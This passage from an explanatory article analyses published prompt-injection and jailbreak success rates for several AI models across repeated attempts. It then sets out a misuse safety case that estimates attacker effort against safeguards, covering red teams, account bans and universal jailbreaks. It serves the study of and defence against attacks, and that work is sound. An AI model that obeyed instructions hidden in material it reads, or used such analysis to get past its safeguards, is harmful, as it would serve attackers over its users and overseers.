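| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The measured success rates are all lower than the formula predicts. The gap is largest for Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, an attacker would almost always succeed within 100 tries, but real attacks failed in 37% of cases.

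The formula is inaccurate when some test situations are easier to attack than others. Suppose Opus 4.5 can be fooled in 63% of situations, with a 7.5% chance on each attempt, and never in the rest. The average success rate is then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, which almost exactly matches the published results. Three data points aren't enough to show that this explanation is right. Some of the situations where every attack failed might yield a success after a thousand attempts, or the hundred attacks might have been too similar to count as separate attempts.

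The explanation affects how many attempts an attacker needs. An overall rate of 4.7% suggests an average of 21 attempts per success. In the example, an attacker would need about 13 attempts in a vulnerable situation and would never succeed in the others. An attacker who can choose the situation would therefore find the model easier to fool than the average of 21 suggests.

A measured curve above the formula would suggest that later attempts do better because attackers learn from their failures. Attackers may still be learning if the curve falls below the formula, because variation between situations can lower the curve more than learning raises it.

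For Opus 4.6, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Under the straight-line formula that Howe and colleagues fitted to laboratory attacks, attackers would need nearly seven times as many attempts to reach the same success rate, if the safeguards left the slope unchanged. But the safeguards might instead have fully protected about a quarter of the vulnerable situations and left the others as easy to attack as before. Results at several attempt counts, with and without the safeguards, would help distinguish these explanations.

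From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 2.5 with one attempt and 2.75 with fifteen. At such low rates, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so an attacker would need roughly 2.5 to 3 times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Meta's Muse Spark was the most robust model from another developer, and attacks on it succeeded within fifteen attempts in 16.5% of cases. According to TechFeed, the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models had become nearly impossible to fool. Adaptive attacks on Opus 5 might succeed more often than the attacks in this benchmark.

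Many published results don't show how attack success grows with repeated attempts. When VentureBeat compared four developers' documentation in 2026, only Anthropic's did. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in material the agent reads. If attacks always succeeded in some situations and never in others, the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts in the same situation would still be 3.77%, whereas it would be 44% if the attempts were independent. The type of attack matters at least as much. When OpenAI's automated attacker gave its instructions to the same model directly, only about 0.05% of attacks succeeded.

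### From attacker effort to estimated risk

Whether seven or seventy hours is enough depends on what attackers want and how long they will keep trying. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates arguments that a model is incapable of serious harm from arguments that safeguards will prevent it. A developer whose model is capable of serious harm needs the second kind. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on how much effort attackers need to find a way past the safeguards.

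In their example, the developer worries about novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need to make. A red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each member has completed after each hour of work. The developer uses these records to estimate E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

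Some defences, such as account bans, need a separate test. If the developer banned every red-team account that looked suspicious, the team would spend most of its time opening new ones. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the team continue after an offence that would have led to a ban, but they add a time penalty equal to how long another team takes to get a new account.

The developer then compares an attacker's progress with and without the safeguards. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant makes Q harmful requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. The safeguards delay the same progress by E(r). If p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after t days without and with safeguards, then

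p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of people who try each year, D is the average harm if one succeeds, and f(t) describes how long they are willing to spend. The developer calculates this with the guarded assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

How much a safeguard reduces successful attacks by doubling the time they take depends on how many attackers would persist, which a developer cannot learn by testing the classifier. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people a year try, and that anyone who completes 50 days of work with an unguarded assistant has a 10% chance of success, while anyone who stops earlier has none. If 20% of them would persist for 50 days, we expect 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2 successes a year. Now suppose safeguards raise the time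 required to 100 days. If only 5% would persist that long, expected successes fall to 0.05 a year, a fourfold reduction. If 18% would, they fall only to 0.18.

By this measure, AISI's 7 hours add little to an attempt that lasts at least two weeks. A novice would need longer than an expert, but even ten times as long is only 70 hours. The safeguards would reduce risk substantially only if novices were far slower than that, if bans and identity checks added much more time, or if the developer patched each jailbreak soon after someone used it.

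A universal jailbreak makes E(r) level off after the first success. If somebody publishes one, E(r) drops to the time it takes to find and copy it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after the model's release, both searching public and criminal sources for jailbreaks and inventing its own. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed an agreed limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. That response would be far too slow for harm that takes only a few days to carry out, and they leave that problem open.

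They also require red-team members to be more skilled than the novices, earn large rewards for success, have no financial stake in the developer, and know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. Apart from routine repairs of known jailbreaks, the developer should not train on the team's attacks, because the classifier might then learn to stop only this team. Anthropic's bounties meet some of these conditions. Participants in the first bounty knew how the system worked and could earn thousands of dollars, although the $95,000 total payout was only about $20 per estimated hour.

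Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false. They want developers to choose cautious values for anything unknown, but warn that too much caution would cause constant false alarms. Red-teaming can improve the estimate of E(r), but the number of people who would try and how long they would persist come from expert judgement.
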